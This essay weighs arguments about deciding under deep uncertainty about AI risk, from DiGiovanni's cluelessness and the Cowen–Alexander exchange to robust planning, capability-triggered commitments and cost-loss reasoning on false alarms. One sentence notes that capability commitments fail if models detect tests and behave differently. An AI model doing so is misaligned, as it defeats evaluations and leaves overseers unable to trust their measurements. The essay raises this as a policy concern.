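In *Cluelessness*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2026) argues that for some purposes even a best guess is unjustified. His argument concerns impartial altruists, who want to do the most good for all sentient beings, however distant. He thinks they may prefer one action to another only if they have reason to expect that an ideal reasoner, who could add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value. But people understand the long-run consequences of their actions very vaguely and haven't even thought of many of them, so they have no reason to expect the ideal reasoner to favour either action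 or to rank them equally.

Being unable to compare two options is different from finding them equal. If a beach holiday and a mountain holiday were exactly equal, adding $20 to one would make it better. But someone who can't compare them may still be unable to after the $20 is added. For the same reason, DiGiovanni rejects the idea that unknown good and bad effects cancel out. He objects that precise guesses about these effects are arbitrary, not just difficult, because two careful people could guess differently and reach opposite conclusions about an AI safety project, and neither could explain why their guess was better.

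One objection to suspending judgement is that people must choose anyway. Someone who suspends judgement about a donation still either gives the money or keeps it. DiGiovanni answers that being forced to choose doesn't give people a reason, based on total consequences, to prefer either option, and that they can turn to other values, such as honesty and compassion. He is right that having to choose doesn't make a guess accurate. But suspending judgement has consequences too, so it isn't a neutral policy.

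In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, the philosopher Richard Chappell goes further, arguing that the evidence may support a particular probability even if nobody can describe a procedure for finding it. He also thinks we should be more confident that starting a nuclear war would be bad in expectation than that all of DiGiovanni's premises are true. When a commenter asked why anyone should trust this judgement over the opposite one, Chappell replied that a sceptic could ask the same about trusting induction over counter-induction.

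The comparison with induction is weaker than Chappell suggests, because everyday inductions have a record of success that guesses about the distant future lack. DiGiovanni accepts intuitive judgements where people understand the mechanisms and have often succeeded in similar cases. Most AI policy falls between everyday induction and guessing about the distant future. A government deciding whether to require security tests is mainly concerned with the next few decades, and it may only need to know whether the risk is above a threshold.

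### Radical agnosticism and the safe uncertainty fallacy

Tyler Cowen argues in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) that society should go ahead with AI despite not knowing where it will lead. Nobody at the start of printing or the fossil-fuel era foresaw the consequences, and he thinks the same is true of AI. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely. He also thinks long discussions make people too pessimistic, because it is easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how a complex society would adapt.

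Scott Alexander responded to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. If a 100-mile-long alien starship approached Earth, nobody would know what to expect, and that would not be reassuring. Listing 99 harmless explanations for the ship and giving each the same probability as an attack would not make people safer. Alexander put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33% and asked what number Cowen meant by "a distant possibility".

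This is a strong objection to any argument that infers safety directly from ignorance. Even a 1% chance of extinction would justify many precautions, so calling the danger distant doesn't settle whether to act. But Alexander also says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. That advice, like the list of explanations for the starship, has the same problem as Laplace's principle of indifference. A person who knows nothing about a ball's colour can't give red, blue and green a probability of 50% each.

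Cowen's best argument compares stopping AI with continuing, without assuming that AI is safe. He says the unusual stability of recent decades is ending anyway, so stopping AI would not preserve it. Stopping would also mean giving up large benefits, including help with other threats to humanity, and might let China take the lead. On this view, people who know little about either path should be reluctant to accept a certain loss for a doubtful gain in safety. Alexander's summary of Cowen's position leaves out this comparison.

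The comparison, however, depends on Cowen's forecasts that the benefits will outweigh the harms, that international cooperation isn't realistic and that a delay would favour China. If the effects of new technologies are as unpredictable as he claims, he shouldn't be very confident in these forecasts. His choice between going ahead and standing still also leaves out intermediate measures, although he supports work on AI alignment and has funded some of it.

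In a later Bloomberg column, Cowen (2023) pointed out that AI pessimists almost never adjust their investments to match their beliefs. He anticipated the reply that money is useless after extinction, and noted that pessimists could give theirs away beforehand. This is fair evidence against people who claim to be nearly certain of disaster. But someone who puts the chance at 33% still sees a two-in-three chance of needing their savings.

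### Plans that don't depend on one forecast

*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* discusses planners who look for options that work reasonably well under many assumptions, rather than the best option under one. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz applied a similar standard to AI. He argued that a plan is bad if it would fail should AI advance very far in 2027, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen that year and has no fallback if they take longer.

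Suppose a government can do nothing, impose emergency restrictions now, or make preparations that let it act quickly later. The total costs, again invented, are:

| Plan | If progress is slow | If progress is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Impose restrictions now | 40 | 40 |
| Prepare to act later | 10 | 50 |

Preparation has the lowest average loss if the chance of fast progress is between 17% and 75%, even though another plan always turns out to be better once the outcome is known. Officials who disagree widely about that chance can therefore still choose the same plan. Preparation might mean training inspectors, drafting emergency powers and protecting models from theft.

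A developer or government can also commit to act when AI reaches a measured level of ability, so that it needn't predict the date. The level has to be low enough to leave time for the response. If a response takes R months and ability doubles every D months, it must begin at a fraction

2<sup>−R/D</sup>

of the level that would be dangerous. Suppose a time horizon of 2,000 hours would be dangerous and the response takes a year. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the response must begin at about 200 hours. At the older rate of seven months, it can wait until about 610. If measurements can be too low by a factor of two, the trigger has to be half as high.

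Such commitments fail if the tests can't measure the relevant ability, as happened when models became too capable for METR's earlier tasks, or if models detect the tests and behave differently. Developers could also delay a test that might trigger expensive obligations, so a commitment should specify who runs the tests, how often, and what happens if the results are unclear.

This makes better measurement valuable under both fast and slow forecasts. In Palmer and Richardson's weather example, if perfect forecasts would save the European economy €100 billion, improving a standard score of forecast skill from 0.1 to 0.2 would raise the savings from €10 billion to €20 billion. But this assumes that people use the forecasts. A more accurate time horizon is of little use to a government that would act the same way whether the horizon was 20 hours or 200. DiGiovanni suggests studying forecasting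 methods in fields where people often discover important considerations they had overlooked, to see which methods work best there.

### False alarms and late responses

If people take a precaution and the danger never comes, they lose C. If they do nothing and it does come, they lose L − C more than they would have by acting. The cost-loss rule balances the two, because at p = C/L the expected costs of these mistakes are equal:

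(1 − p)C = p(L − C)

An unnecessary restriction on AI could delay medical treatments, lower incomes and protect large companies from competitors that can't afford to comply. It could also give a less careful country the lead. Governments may keep emergency powers after the emergency ends, or use them for something else. EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports Cowen's view that people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state over an uncertain risk.

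A late response can harm people who had no say in the decision, and some of that harm may be permanent. By then businesses and hospitals may depend on the systems that officials want to withdraw. Late measures are also likely to be rushed, and therefore harsher and worse designed, so a government that waits to protect freedom may restrict it more than if it had acted earlier. In the worst case, people might no longer be able to respond at all.

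Suppose a one-year pause would delay treatments that save 100,000 lives. If the pause were certain to prevent a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people, it would save more lives than it lost, on average, whenever the chance of that catastrophe was above 1 in 80,000. If it removed only a hundredth of the risk, the threshold would be 1 in 800. But if the pause also added 0.1 percentage points to the risk of an equally deadly catastrophe, that increase alone would cause eight million deaths on average. The delayed treatments therefore matter much less to the calculation than whether the pause would raise or lower the overall risk.

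False alarms can also make people ignore later warnings. Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, estimate that the villagers in Aesop's fable lose $60 of work by answering the shepherd boy's alarm and could lose $600 of sheep if they ignore it. The boy should therefore raise the alarm once the chance of a wolf reaches 10%, even though up to 90% of his alarms might be false. But if the villagers respond less often after false alarms, he may do better to wait until he is more confident. In one version of the model, the best threshold for a very cheap precaution rises from near zero to about 58%.

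This only weakly supports holding back warnings about AI. Roulston and Smith found that when high-probability forecasts are rare and the public is very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold for warning reduces the expected cost only slightly, often by less than 5%. They also averaged over many warnings, whereas people might get only one chance to prevent an AI catastrophe. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% can protect their credibility by giving that number and asking first for measures that would be worthwhile even if nothing happened.
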